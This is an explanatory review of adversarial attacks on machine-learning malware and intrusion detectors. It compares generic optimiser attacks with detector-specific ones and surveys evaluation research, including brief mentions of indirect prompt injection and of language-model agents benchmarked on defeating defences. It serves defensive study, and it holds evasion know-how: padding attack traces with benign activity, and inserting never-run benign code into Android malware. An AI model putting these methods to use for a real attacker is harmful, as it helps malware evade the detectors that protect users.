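# Generic and detector-specific attacks on machine-learning security classifiers: what each reveals about design flaws

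## What is a security classifier, and how does a generic attack on it differ from a detector-specific one?

A security classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning system that labels files, processes, hosts or network traffic as benign or malicious. Antivirus products and intrusion-detection systems run classifiers alongside older techniques such as signatures, which match threats that analysts have already catalogued. Malware writers can evade a signature by altering their program enough, but a classifier generalises from examples, so it has some chance of catching a program that nobody has seen before.

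Unlike most classifiers, detectors have opponents. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that research on fooling classifiers developed mainly in image recognition, where hardly anyone has a real motive to get a cat classified as a dog. Ransomware authors do have a motive to evade detection, because they earn nothing when an antivirus product stops their ransomware.

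Researchers attack detectors in two ways. A generic attack treats the detector like any other classifier and uses an optimiser to search for an input that it gets wrong. A detector-specific attack starts from how the detector turns programs and events into features and graphs. Some security researchers argue that a generic attack shows only that a detector can fail, while a detector-specific attack exposes the flaw in its design. If they are right, engineers can learn little about what to repair from much of the published robustness testing.

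### From a file or an event log to a verdict

A detector processes a raw object, such as a program file or a log of system events, in a series of steps. Feature extraction turns the object into measurements, and an encoding step converts these into a fixed-length vector. A model maps the vector to a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

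Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, provide notation for the first part of this chain. The problem space $Z$ contains the real objects (programs, documents, event traces), and the feature space $X$ contains the vectors. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each object $z$ to its vector $x = \varphi(z)$, which is the model's only input.

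Supervised detectors learn from labelled examples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 3.2 million files for training and testing such malware detectors. It labels a file malicious when at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and benign when no product flags it on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. For a Windows program, the extraction code reads the fields of the file header, counts how often each byte value occurs, searches for 76 strings or string patterns, and records details of the digital signature and any of 88 parsing errors and warnings. The code turns these features into a vector of 2,568 numbers, and a model trained on the labelled vectors learns which combinations go with malware. Android detectors often use the DREBIN feature set instead, which represents an app as a list of up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no entries,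 according to *DeepTrust* (2025).

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like, without examples of attacks, and raises an alarm when activity departs far enough from it. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues studied intrusion detectors that apply this method to provenance graphs. A provenance graph records the activity on one computer. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the system events that link them. The detectors in the survey all learned without attack labels. The researchers consider this appropriate because training a detector on known attacks builds in assumptions about how attackers behave.

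They describe the whole family with one formula. A detector raises an alarm on a graph $G$ when

$$F(E(N(G))) \geq \alpha$$

Here $N$ cuts the graph into small substructures, such as a node's neighbourhood or a path. $E$ encodes these substructures as a vector, called an embedding. $F$ measures the distance from that vector to the nearest one learned from benign graphs, and $\alpha$ is the threshold.

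For example, StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors in the family, collects each node's neighbours within a set number of hops and cuts that neighbourhood into chunks of limited size. It hashes each chunk to a vector of plus and minus ones, adds up the vectors of all the chunks, and keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum. During training, it clusters the vectors of benign graphs. A new graph triggers an alarm if its vector lies more than three standard deviations from the centre of every cluster. In the configuration that Goyal and colleagues tested, the vector has 1,000 entries regardless of the graph's size. Unicorn, which is more elaborate, keeps a histogram of how often each substructure occurs and updates it as the graph grows.

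Each of these mappings discards information, and many different programs share the same 2,568 numbers. Most of the security knowledge enters when someone decides which facts about a program to keep. As *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out, malware experts write the feature mapping, while the classifier behind it is typically a general-purpose algorithm that cannot exploit the structure of program files. An attacker can target either the feature mapping or the classifier.

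### Evasion and the standard objective

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that an already trained detector labels it benign. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do lets defenders test against a worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between; in security, a common assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation but not the trained model. NIST classifies an attacker who can see the detector's confidence scores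 as black-box, while Rosenberg and colleagues classify the same attacker as gray-box.

The usual way to find an adversarial example is to pose an optimisation problem. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x') = t$$

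where $x$ is the original vector, $x'$ the altered one, $H$ the classifier and $t$ the label that the attacker wants, here "benign". $D$ is a measure of distance. It may be the ordinary straight-line distance (the $L_2$ norm) or the largest change to any single feature (the $L_\infty$ norm). Both came into use in computer vision, where a small distance stands for the requirement that a person should notice no difference between two pictures. Nobody looks at the feature vector of a program, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the size of the change matters less once the attacker modifies real software.

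The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every feature by the largest permitted change $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the model's loss $L$ for the target label $t$: $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the vector back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of $x$.

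FGSM works so well on long vectors because the effects of tiny changes to each feature add up. If a model's malware score is a weighted sum of the features, one FGSM step lowers it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be enough to change the verdict when there are thousands of features.

Both methods are white-box because they need the model's gradients. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate the gradients instead. The zeroth-order method ZOO, for example, raises and lowers a feature by a small amount $h$ and divides the difference between the two scores by $2h$. Decision-based attacks need only the final label.

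### Generic and detector-specific attacks

The optimisation problem above contains nothing specific to malware. PGD needs a vector, a differentiable model and a target label, so the same code runs on photographs, loan applications and network traffic. PGD is a generic attack, which Goyal and colleagues call domain-general, because it uses no knowledge of the security task. Standard software libraries include it, which partly explains its popularity.

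To design a detector-specific attack, an analyst first studies how the detector works. Goyal and colleagues examined what the encodings of five provenance-graph detectors discard, and predicted which additions of ordinary activity would make an attack look benign. StreamSpot, for example, adds up chunks of the graph with equal weight, so enough ordinary activity should outweigh the malicious part. The attack tests this hypothesis about the design, and if it holds for StreamSpot, it should also hold for other detectors that add up their substructures in the same way.

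White-box access does not make an attack detector-specific. PGD can use every weight of a neural network without any information about what feature 591 represents. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues reasoned from the general design of each detector, and they also tested their attacks on versions whose settings the attacker had guessed wrongly.

Some attacks fall between the two because they use knowledge of the domain but not of the detector. AIMED, an attack on Windows malware detectors, has the rules of the program format built in. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate variants of a file until one gets past the classifier, which it treats as a black box. The literature often calls such a method domain-specific, but building AIMED did not require studying any particular detector's features.

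### Knowledge, space and realism

Generic and detector-specific attacks differ in the knowledge built into the method. Two other distinctions are often confused with this one. The first is whether the attack works in feature space, on vectors, or in problem space, on real objects. The second is whether the output is realistic, meaning that it corresponds to a real object that still does its malicious work. Generic attacks often change vectors and produce unrealistic output, while detector-specific attacks often edit real programs and produce working malware, but there are exceptions to both patterns.

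Problem-space attacks solve a different optimisation problem. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' version, the attacker looks for the shortest sequence $T$ of permitted edits such that $H(\varphi(T(z))) = t$, with further conditions on the edited object $T(z)$. The attacker edits the object, and the feature vector changes only as a result. Because $\varphi$ for software usually cannot be inverted or differentiated, an attack that succeeds in one space may fail in the other. *DeepTrust* reports that the benchmark behind a malware-detection competition at the SaTML 2025 conference therefore has separate tracks for altered feature vectors and for attacks that modify the Android apps themselves.

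Dyrmishi and colleagues ran attacks on text classifiers, botnet detectors and Windows malware detectors, and several of these attacks do not fit a simple division into generic and detector-specific.

An attack designed for a specific domain can still be unrealistic. DeepWordBug is designed for text and modifies sentences directly, so it is both domain-specific and a problem-space attack. But it works by changing characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", and Dyrmishi and colleagues class it as unrealistic. When they ran its successful examples through a proofreading service, the corrections filtered out 87.4% of them, compared with 7.31% for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

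FENCE, an attack on botnet detectors, works in feature space but is also realistic. Like PGD, it follows gradients, but it changes the feature with the largest gradient and then recomputes the features that depend on it. For example, total bytes still equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. This construction guarantees feature vectors that some real traffic could produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept FENCE as realistic because of that guarantee and a check that every example met the known constraints on the features.

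Knowing a detector's design also doesn't determine which space an attacker works in. Goyal and colleagues derived their attacks from the detectors' designs, but built them in feature space, as modified graphs, before carrying them out on a live machine.

Even obeying the stated constraints does not prove that an attack is realistic. MoEvA2 is a generic search method that uses a list of rules added by a domain expert. On Windows malware, all of its examples obeyed the rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues still class it as unrealistic there because nobody can guarantee that a program with such a feature vector exists. The table shows how they classify the five attacks.

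| Attack | Knowledge built into it | Works in | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | feature space | no |
| MoEvA2 | generic search, plus rules from an expert | feature space | no (Windows malware) |
| FENCE | dependencies among traffic features | feature space | yes |
| DeepWordBug | words and characters | problem space | no |
| AIMED | Windows program format | problem space | yes |

The search method does not determine whether an attack is generic or detector-specific either. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applied five generic attacks to security classifiers without enforcing any rules about valid features. One of them, Square Attack, alters random square-shaped patches of the input. According to the paper, its output is no more likely to be consistent with what the features mean than that of the gradient-based attack FGSM.

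An attack can also be realistic without showing why the detector failed. A file that AIMED has evolved is working malware that gets past the detector, and in that sense it is a serious finding. But the genetic algorithm kept the file because it scored well, and the score doesn't explain why the detector missed it.

### The claim

Goyal, Han, Wang and Bates made the most direct case against generic attacks at the NDSS security conference in 2023. They argue that an adversarial example by itself does not give a general strategy for evasion, carry over to attacks on related systems, or show the design flaw that made it possible. They maintain that their own attacks do all three. They expect others to use adversarial examples against provenance-graph detectors, but think that blindly applying existing methods would not reveal the structural weaknesses of those detectors even if it worked.

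These claims need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can test whether an adversarial example carries over to another detector by running it there. Whether the example leads to a strategy or to a flaw depends partly on what people do with it. Goyal and colleagues write about the mere existence of an adversarial sample and about methods applied blindly, so an analyst who patiently studied a few thousand samples might still be able to work back to the flaw. Their experiments could not settle this, because the one generic method they ran, a reinforcement-learning attack called RL-S2V, never produced a successful example to study.

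## What does a successful generic adversarial example tell a defender?

A successful generic attack gives the defender an altered vector $x'$ that the detector labels benign, and its distance $D(x, x')$ from the original vector $x$. Running the attack on a whole test set also gives a success rate, the share of malicious inputs for which the optimiser found an evading vector within the permitted distance.

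Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the usual measure as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true label of input $x$, and $\delta_{adv}$ is the most damaging change the optimiser found within the permitted distance. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the classifier gets the altered input wrong and 0 otherwise, so the expression is an error rate under attack. Because the optimiser may miss a more damaging change, the true error rate may be higher than measured.

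The distance is harder to interpret for programs than for pictures. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker replacing a Windows function call that writes to a file. The new call could read a file or write to the Windows registry, and it is unclear which is the smaller change. Some changes to a program also take more effort than others. Appending text strings to a malware file is much easier than adding function calls, whereas every pixel in a picture is equally easy to change. A change that covers a short distance can therefore be harder to make than one that covers a long distance.

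To repair the detector, a defender needs answers that the vector, the distance and the success rate do not contain:

- Which stage of the pipeline failed? Feature extraction may have dropped the fact that separated the attack from normal activity, or the encoding may have blurred it. The model may also have drawn its boundary in the wrong place, or the threshold may be too lenient.
- Would retraining help? It can move a badly drawn boundary, but it cannot separate an attack from benign activity if the feature mapping gives both the same vector.
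- Do related detectors share the weakness? If it lies in a widely used feature set, it affects every detector built on that set. If it lies in one model's weights, it may disappear the next time somebody trains the model.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, even when the two were trained on different data. But an example that fools two detectors does not show a defender what the detectors have in common.

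### A constructed example

In an invented example, a detector cuts a trace of system events into substructures and raises an alarm when more than 5% of them are unfamiliar, meaning absent from the benign training data. An attack trace has 100 substructures, of which 20 are unfamiliar, so it raises an alarm. A generic method searches the feature space, which here is just the share of unfamiliar substructures, and finds that lowering this share from 20% to 5% evades detection.

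That result is correct, but two different changes to the trace would produce it. The attacker could drop 16 of the unfamiliar steps, leaving 4 among 84, or 4.8%. In this example the unfamiliar steps are the attack's own, so dropping most of them breaks the attack. The attacker could instead keep every step and add 300 familiar substructures through ordinary activity. The share is then 20 in 400, exactly 5%, and the attack still works.

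The second change follows a general rule. If a trace has $a$ unfamiliar substructures among $n$, then adding $k$ familiar ones lowers the share to $a/(n+k)$. With a threshold $t$, the detector stays silent when

$$\frac{a}{n+k} \leq t, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k \geq \frac{a}{t} - n$$

The number of additions required is finite for any threshold above zero, so enough padding will hide an attack of any size. A stricter threshold only increases that number. Halving $t$ to 2.5% raises it from 300 to 700, since $20/0.025 - 100 = 700$. In feature space the same change looks minor, because the distance to evasion grows only from 15 percentage points to 17.5. A defender could not tell from either measurement alone that the flaw is still there.

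Retraining does no better, because the detector uses only the share of unfamiliar substructures in a trace. It can't distinguish a padded attack at 5% from a benign trace at 5%, so adding padded attacks to the training data could at most shift the threshold. The flaw is that the detector divides by the length of the trace. A detector that instead raised an alarm at more than 5 unfamiliar substructures would catch the padded attack, because the count stays at 20 however much padding the attacker adds.

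Counting causes more false alarms on long traces. Suppose that 1% of normal activity is unfamiliar. A benign trace of 100 substructures contains about 1 unfamiliar substructure, which triggers neither rule. A benign trace of 1,000 contains about 10, which triggers the counting rule even though the share is far below 5%. Counting also stops only this one evasion, and an attack that needs no more than 5 unfamiliar steps would still get through.

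| Alarm rule | Familiar additions that hide the attack | Benign traces that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 5% | 300 | those with a share above 5% |
| Share above 2.5% | 700 | also those between 2.5% and 5% |
| More than 5 unfamiliar | no number is enough | long ones, even with a low share |

The padding rule holds only if everything the attacker adds is familiar. If a fraction $u$ of the additions is unfamiliar, the requirement becomes $k \geq (a - tn)/(t - u)$, provided that $u$ is below the threshold $t$. At $u = 1\%$ the attacker needs 375 additions instead of 300, and once $u$ reaches $t$, padding stops working. A defender who understands the flaw, and not only the generic result that "5% evades", therefore has a reason to ask how well an attacker could imitate normal activity on this particular machine.

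With only one feature, an analyst would probably guess the flaw anyway. Guessing is harder with an EMBER2024 vector, which has 2,568 features, and a generic attack may change many of them at once. Goyal and colleagues found dilution flaws of this kind in real detectors by studying the detectors' encodings, although generic methods have sometimes led researchers to flaws too.

### What generic tests do well

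Generic attacks take little effort to run and are easy to repeat under the same conditions, so a defender can use them to compare models. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) demonstrate this benefit with spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014. They trained four support vector machines and four logistic regression models on 10,000 emails, using between 1,000 and 20,000 words as features. All eight models performed very similarly on ordinary mail.

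Biggio and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the weight of every word and may add or obscure a limited number of words in each message. All eight models were linear, so the best attack is easy to compute. The attacker goes through the words in order of absolute weight, inserting those that count towards legitimate mail and obscuring those that count towards spam, until reaching the limit. They applied these changes directly to the vectors, without rewriting any emails.

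Changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the model, was enough to get every spam message past the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 features was the most robust at every limit on changed words, though its ordinary accuracy gave no reason to prefer it. This result helps a designer pick a model but doesn't explain why that one was more robust.

A generic test can also provide a worst-case bound. If the permitted changes include everything a real attacker could do to the vector, and none of them evades the detector, then no real attack will either. A test that gives the attacker unrealistic power can be useful in the same way. Biggio and colleagues also examined a login system that checks both face and fingerprint. They simulated a perfect forgery of one trait by giving the impostor the real user's matching score for it. At a setting that normally let in 0.1% of impostors, the system accepted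 10% with a perfect fake face and about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. The researchers concede that assuming perfect forgeries may be too pessimistic, but a designer can still use the figures as upper limits for forgeries of a single trait.

The bound is worthless if the permitted changes leave out something the attacker can do. In the constructed example, a test that allowed the share to fall by at most 10 percentage points would find no evasion, because a share of 10% still sets off the alarm, but the attacker with 300 additions would still get through. The bound also requires proof that no permitted vector evades detection, and failing to find one in a search does not prove that none exists. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

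Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation framework independent of any application offers "only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks", and that more detailed guidelines would have to account for the application's constraints and include a model of its attackers.

Another of their experiments shows that an explanation can come from outside the framework. They tested an anomaly detector that reads how often each byte value occurs in a network packet, and simulated an attacker who slips samples into its training data. This is poisoning rather than evasion, but the same point applies. With one setting of the model, performance dropped sharply, and at about 1% of injected samples it was already worse than with the alternative setting, which lost very little even beyond 30%. The test was enough to choose between the settings, but the researchers needed their knowledge of the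 algorithm to explain the difference. The fragile setting builds a narrow peak around every training sample, including the injected ones, so it accepts intrusions that resemble them.

### Threat models without a security setting

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined whether the permitted changes match an attacker's real options. They found that well over fifty papers on defences followed much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may alter it by no more than a small distance $\varepsilon$. Many of these papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need a change too small for anyone to notice, but could not find a convincing example.

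Malware fits these rules poorly. Malware writers choose the program they start from and can rewrite it however they like, as long as it still does its job. Gilmer and colleagues consider it implausible that attackers would start from a randomly chosen sample and make only changes that are small in the defender's own feature space. Yet at least two papers had proposed defences for malware classifiers against roughly this kind of change. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection from their criticism.

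The best defence at the time for models that classify handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit and altered only the background, so that a person could still read the digit. The defended model misclassified every one of these images. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, typically within about six tries and without any knowledge of how it worked.

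Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly dissents. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM finds such errors, since a single predictable step causes an error with very high probability in most undefended models. He also defends the study of small changes as basic research that may bear on security later. His argument is a good reason to take a generic attack's success seriously, but it doesn't show which part of the design produced the error.

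### Attacks written for a particular defence

A generic attack that fails can mislead a defender more than one that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial images so that a classifier could reject them. They first ran a strong generic attack that ignored these defences, and six of the ten performed much worse than their inventors had claimed. Others appeared to work, including one that caught 98.5% of the adversarial images made from handwritten digits.

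Carlini and Wagner then adapted the attack to each defence. Sometimes they only had to aim the existing attack at the defended network instead of the original one. This defeated the defence with the 98.5% detection rate every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger. For other defences, they had to write a new loss function, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, to find images that fooled both the classifier and the defence. None of the ten defences withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

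One defence that Carlini and Wagner tested ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. They first tried the kind of loss that had defeated earlier defences, but the defence still caught 60% of the images. They traced the problem to the optimiser, which has to balance the size of the change against the chance of evasion. No balance worked well because of the scale of the defence's score. They then wrote a new loss that summed the results from several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and reached 98% success. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

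In another case, two experts found out why a defence seemed to work. It relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images of digits, which came from the pixels at the edges. Those pixels are almost always zero in the digit dataset, but the attack left them slightly above zero. The difference vanished on a dataset of colour photographs. Adversarial examples can therefore contain the clue to a flaw, but in this case the experts had to look for it.

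### How evaluation has changed

The accepted standard now addresses these criticisms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats an adaptive attack as a necessary part of any proposed defence. The tester designs this attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. The paper also suggests running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, the defence has failed on all of them, although each attack alone would suggest 50% robustness.

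*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". It advises testers to ask why a defence stops existing attacks and to customise the attacks accordingly. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence spoils the gradients that the attack's optimiser follows, so the optimiser fails even though just as many evading inputs exist as before.

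*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the proportion of new defences that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from nearly zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. The tests were often still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had undergone adaptive tests. They found that inventors commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

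Tramèr and colleagues used a method similar to the one Goyal and colleagues used on provenance-graph detectors. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why it might fail, and built an attack to test them. Most of the tools were standard, and the attacks were often simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

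That conclusion has since weakened. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to produce images that defeat it. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real research implementations. Another succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified teaching versions, but only 13% of the real ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. But the benchmark measures only whether the attack works, so an agent can get a perfect score without identifying the flaw.

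Adaptive testing is also not universal. Indirect prompt injections hide instructions in text that a language model will read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic evaluations of defences against them still use non-adaptive attacks, which it describes as valuable mainly as a baseline.

Adapting the attack to the defence also does not answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection about realism. Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under the rules its inventors had chosen, and in all thirteen cases those rules limited the distance between the original and the altered input. For malware, a tester could follow the same procedure carefully and still produce a feature vector that no working program has.

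## Why do many generic perturbations correspond to no working program or attack?

A generic attack produces a feature vector. To use it, an attacker needs a program that the feature mapping $\varphi$ turns into that vector, and often no such program exists. Even when one does, the vector doesn't show how to write it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### From a vector back to a program

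An Android detector might record, among many other features, whether an app's code contains a call that reads the phone's location, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose an optimiser finds that changing this entry from 0 to 1 would make a malicious app look more benign. Thousands of different apps have a 1 in that position, and the entry doesn't specify where in the code the call belongs, which arguments it needs or what the app should do with the result. Because many programs share one vector, the feature map $\varphi$ has no inverse for the attacker to apply.

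Some feature vectors don't correspond to any possible object. For example, a detector for Windows files may store the share of the file that each of the 256 possible byte values takes up, and in any real file these shares add up to 1. FGSM moves every entry up or down by $\varepsilon$ without regard to the total, so the shares in its output usually no longer add up to 1. It can also change a yes-or-no entry, which must be 0 or 1, to a value such as 0.3.

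Other vectors belong to programs that exist but don't work. An app can contain the location call without requesting the permission for it, but the call fails when the app runs.

This is less of a problem for images. The feature mapping inside an image classifier also has no inverse, but it is differentiable, so an optimiser can follow the gradient back to individual pixels and adjust them slightly. The location entry, by contrast, changes from 0 to 1 when someone adds the call, with no values in between. An attacker can use the gradient to find which entries of the vector to change, but can't follow it back to the code.

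### Four conditions for a realistic attack

A problem-space attack, as described earlier, searches for a sequence of edits $T$ to an object $z$. Pierazzi and colleagues spell out the conditions that the edited object must meet:

$$\text{minimise } f_t(\varphi(T(z))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma$$

For a detector with two labels, $f_t$ is the malicious score minus the benign score, so a negative value means evasion. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Gamma$ is a set of four constraints:

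- **Available transformations.** The attacker can use only certain edits. Attacks on software often allow only additions, because removing code might break the malware.
- **Preserved semantics.** The edited program must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so researchers settle for a set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to automate and may require human judges.
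- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning that takes place before the classifier reads the object, such as the removal of code that can never run.

An attack can meet some of these constraints and fail others. One earlier Android attack only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The malware kept working, but a filter that removes permissions the code never uses would undo the attack.

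The constraints on objects determine which changes to the vector are possible. Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Omega$ for the constraints that can be stated in terms of the vector, such as a rule that an entry may change from 0 to 1 but not back. Other requirements can't be stated this way. If the vector doesn't include a program's size, no rule about vectors can keep that size within the normal range.

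### Side-effect features

An attacker who adds the location call must also add code that prepares its arguments, and perhaps a library that the call depends on. The detector reads these additions too. If the optimiser asked for a change $\delta^*$, the edited program has the vector

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features: changes that nobody wanted but that the program needs in order to satisfy $\Gamma$. They follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they can push the score either way.

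Side effects can defeat an attack, as in this invented example. A linear detector adds up the weights of the features present in an app and raises an alarm when the total is above zero. A malicious app scores +1.0. The optimiser picks a benign feature with weight −1.2, which alone would lower the score to −0.2. But the only working code with that feature also contains two others, with weights +0.3 and +0.1, so the edited app scores +0.2 and still raises an alarm.

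If the app had already contained both of those extra features, adding them again would not have changed its yes-or-no vector, and the score would have been −0.2 after all. The same code can therefore hide one program but not another. For real software, an attacker generally can't compute $\eta$ in advance and has to make the edit and then measure $\eta$.

### When does a realistic attack exist?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realistic attack on an object exists only if some change $\delta$ that satisfies $\Omega$ evades the detector in feature space. A feature-space search is therefore a reasonable first step, but finding an evading vector doesn't prove that a real attack exists.

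They also prove a sufficient condition. An attack certainly exists if an evading $\delta$ exists and the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly:

$$\forall \delta \models \Omega, \;\; \exists T: \;\; T(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta$$

Digital images come close to this, because an attacker can set each pixel independently of the others. Software rarely does, but the condition may hold for some features. An attacker can then restrict the search to those features, knowing that every vector found this way has a matching program.

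Between the two conditions lie cases where an evading vector exists but no evading program does. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, examines this possibility from the defender's side. He writes $\mathcal{V}(m)$ for all variants of a malware sample $m$ that still work, and defines the set of variants that get past a detector $D$:

$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{\, m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) \mid D(m') = 0 \,\}$$

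Here 0 means "benign". Every variant must keep its malicious function, so $D$ may flag them all, in which case the set is empty and every attack fails. Even when the set isn't empty, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that a search will find a member.

The argument shows only that the set of evading variants can be empty, which is trivially true for a detector that flags every file. It doesn't show that the set is empty for any particular sample and useful detector. The definition also covers only variants of one program. Rullo's own example is ransomware that stops encrypting files directly and instead injects its code into another process. A proof that the old version had no evading variants would not apply to the new one.

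Rullo makes the argument because defenders sometimes try to generate evading malware for training data, and the attempt may not produce any. His own method creates artificial embeddings instead of editing programs. It does this for MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, by shifting the embeddings of benign files towards those of a malware family. In his baseline test, MalConv's training data included only five samples of a family, and the next ten were used for testing. MalConv missed 10.5% of the test samples across 57 families. Rullo reports that training on the artificial embeddings improved detection of unseen variants. The result concerns the supply of training data and doesn't identify a flaw in how MalConv works.

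### Evading an Android detector with working apps

An attacker can search for edits in two main ways. A problem-driven search starts with random edits and keeps those that lower the model's score, as a genetic algorithm does. A gradient-driven search uses the model's gradient to choose which features to aim for, then looks for edits that produce them, at least roughly. Pierazzi and colleagues built a gradient-driven attack on Android malware detectors, assuming the attacker knew everything about the target.

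The researchers tested two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that uses the yes-or-no feature set of the same name, extracted without running the app. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The researchers collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious, and trained the detectors on a random 66%. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the remainder, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so the hardening had considerably reduced detection even before any attack. The researchers attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had caught.

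For the attack, they took the 500 features that counted most strongly toward a benign classification and searched real benign apps for working pieces of code that contained them. They estimated each piece's side effects by placing it in a minimal app they built, and discarded any piece that looked malicious overall. For each malicious app, they then added pieces, starting with those that would lower its score most. In early trials, the modified apps tended to accumulate permissions, so they allowed each piece to add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

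The added code sits behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs and the malicious behaviour stays the same. Automated analysis can't easily recognise that these conditions are always false. The researchers also installed and started the edited apps on an emulator, which they describe as a basic check because it doesn't exercise every function.

Every edited app evaded its detector, but this 100% rate excludes apps that crashed the code-editing tool, so the rate across all detected malware is lower. The researchers attribute the crashes to bugs in the tool. Editing usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

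Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, more than 50 on average. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in general statistics from those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Since one piece of benign code can bring in many features at once, the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation of Sec-SVM, which used such a measure, overestimated its robustness.

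The experiment also suggests that, in this design, benign features can cancel out malicious ones and code that never runs counts as much as code that does. Sec-SVM shares both properties because it changes only the weights. The researchers address the first by discussing classifiers whose score can only rise as features are added. The second follows from how they built the attack, since the added code never runs and would have had no effect on a detector that ignored such code.

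### Giving the optimiser rules

A constrained feature-space attack still changes feature vectors rather than real programs, but the optimiser can use only vectors that satisfy written rules about the domain. The simplest rules set a lower and an upper limit on the change to each feature, $\delta_{lb} \leq \delta \leq \delta_{ub}$. For software, a lower limit of zero means that the attacker can add things but not remove them. Other rules link features, as in FENCE, the attack on botnet detectors described earlier. Such attacks usually take less work than editing real programs, and good rules exclude many impossible vectors.

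If a rule is missing, the optimiser will produce vectors that break it whenever doing so lowers the loss. Suppose the rules for the Android detector allow any entry to change from 0 to 1 but omit the requirement that an app making the location call must have the matching permission. If the call lowers the malware score and the permission raises it, the optimiser will add the call without the permission. The resulting vector obeys every written rule and evades the detector, but the call fails in the corresponding app. A defender who trusted this result would repair a weakness that nobody could exploit in that way.

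Rules that are too strict cause the opposite error. As with any worst-case test, finding no evasion means little if the rules exclude something a real attacker can do, such as rewriting part of the malware to remove a suspicious call.

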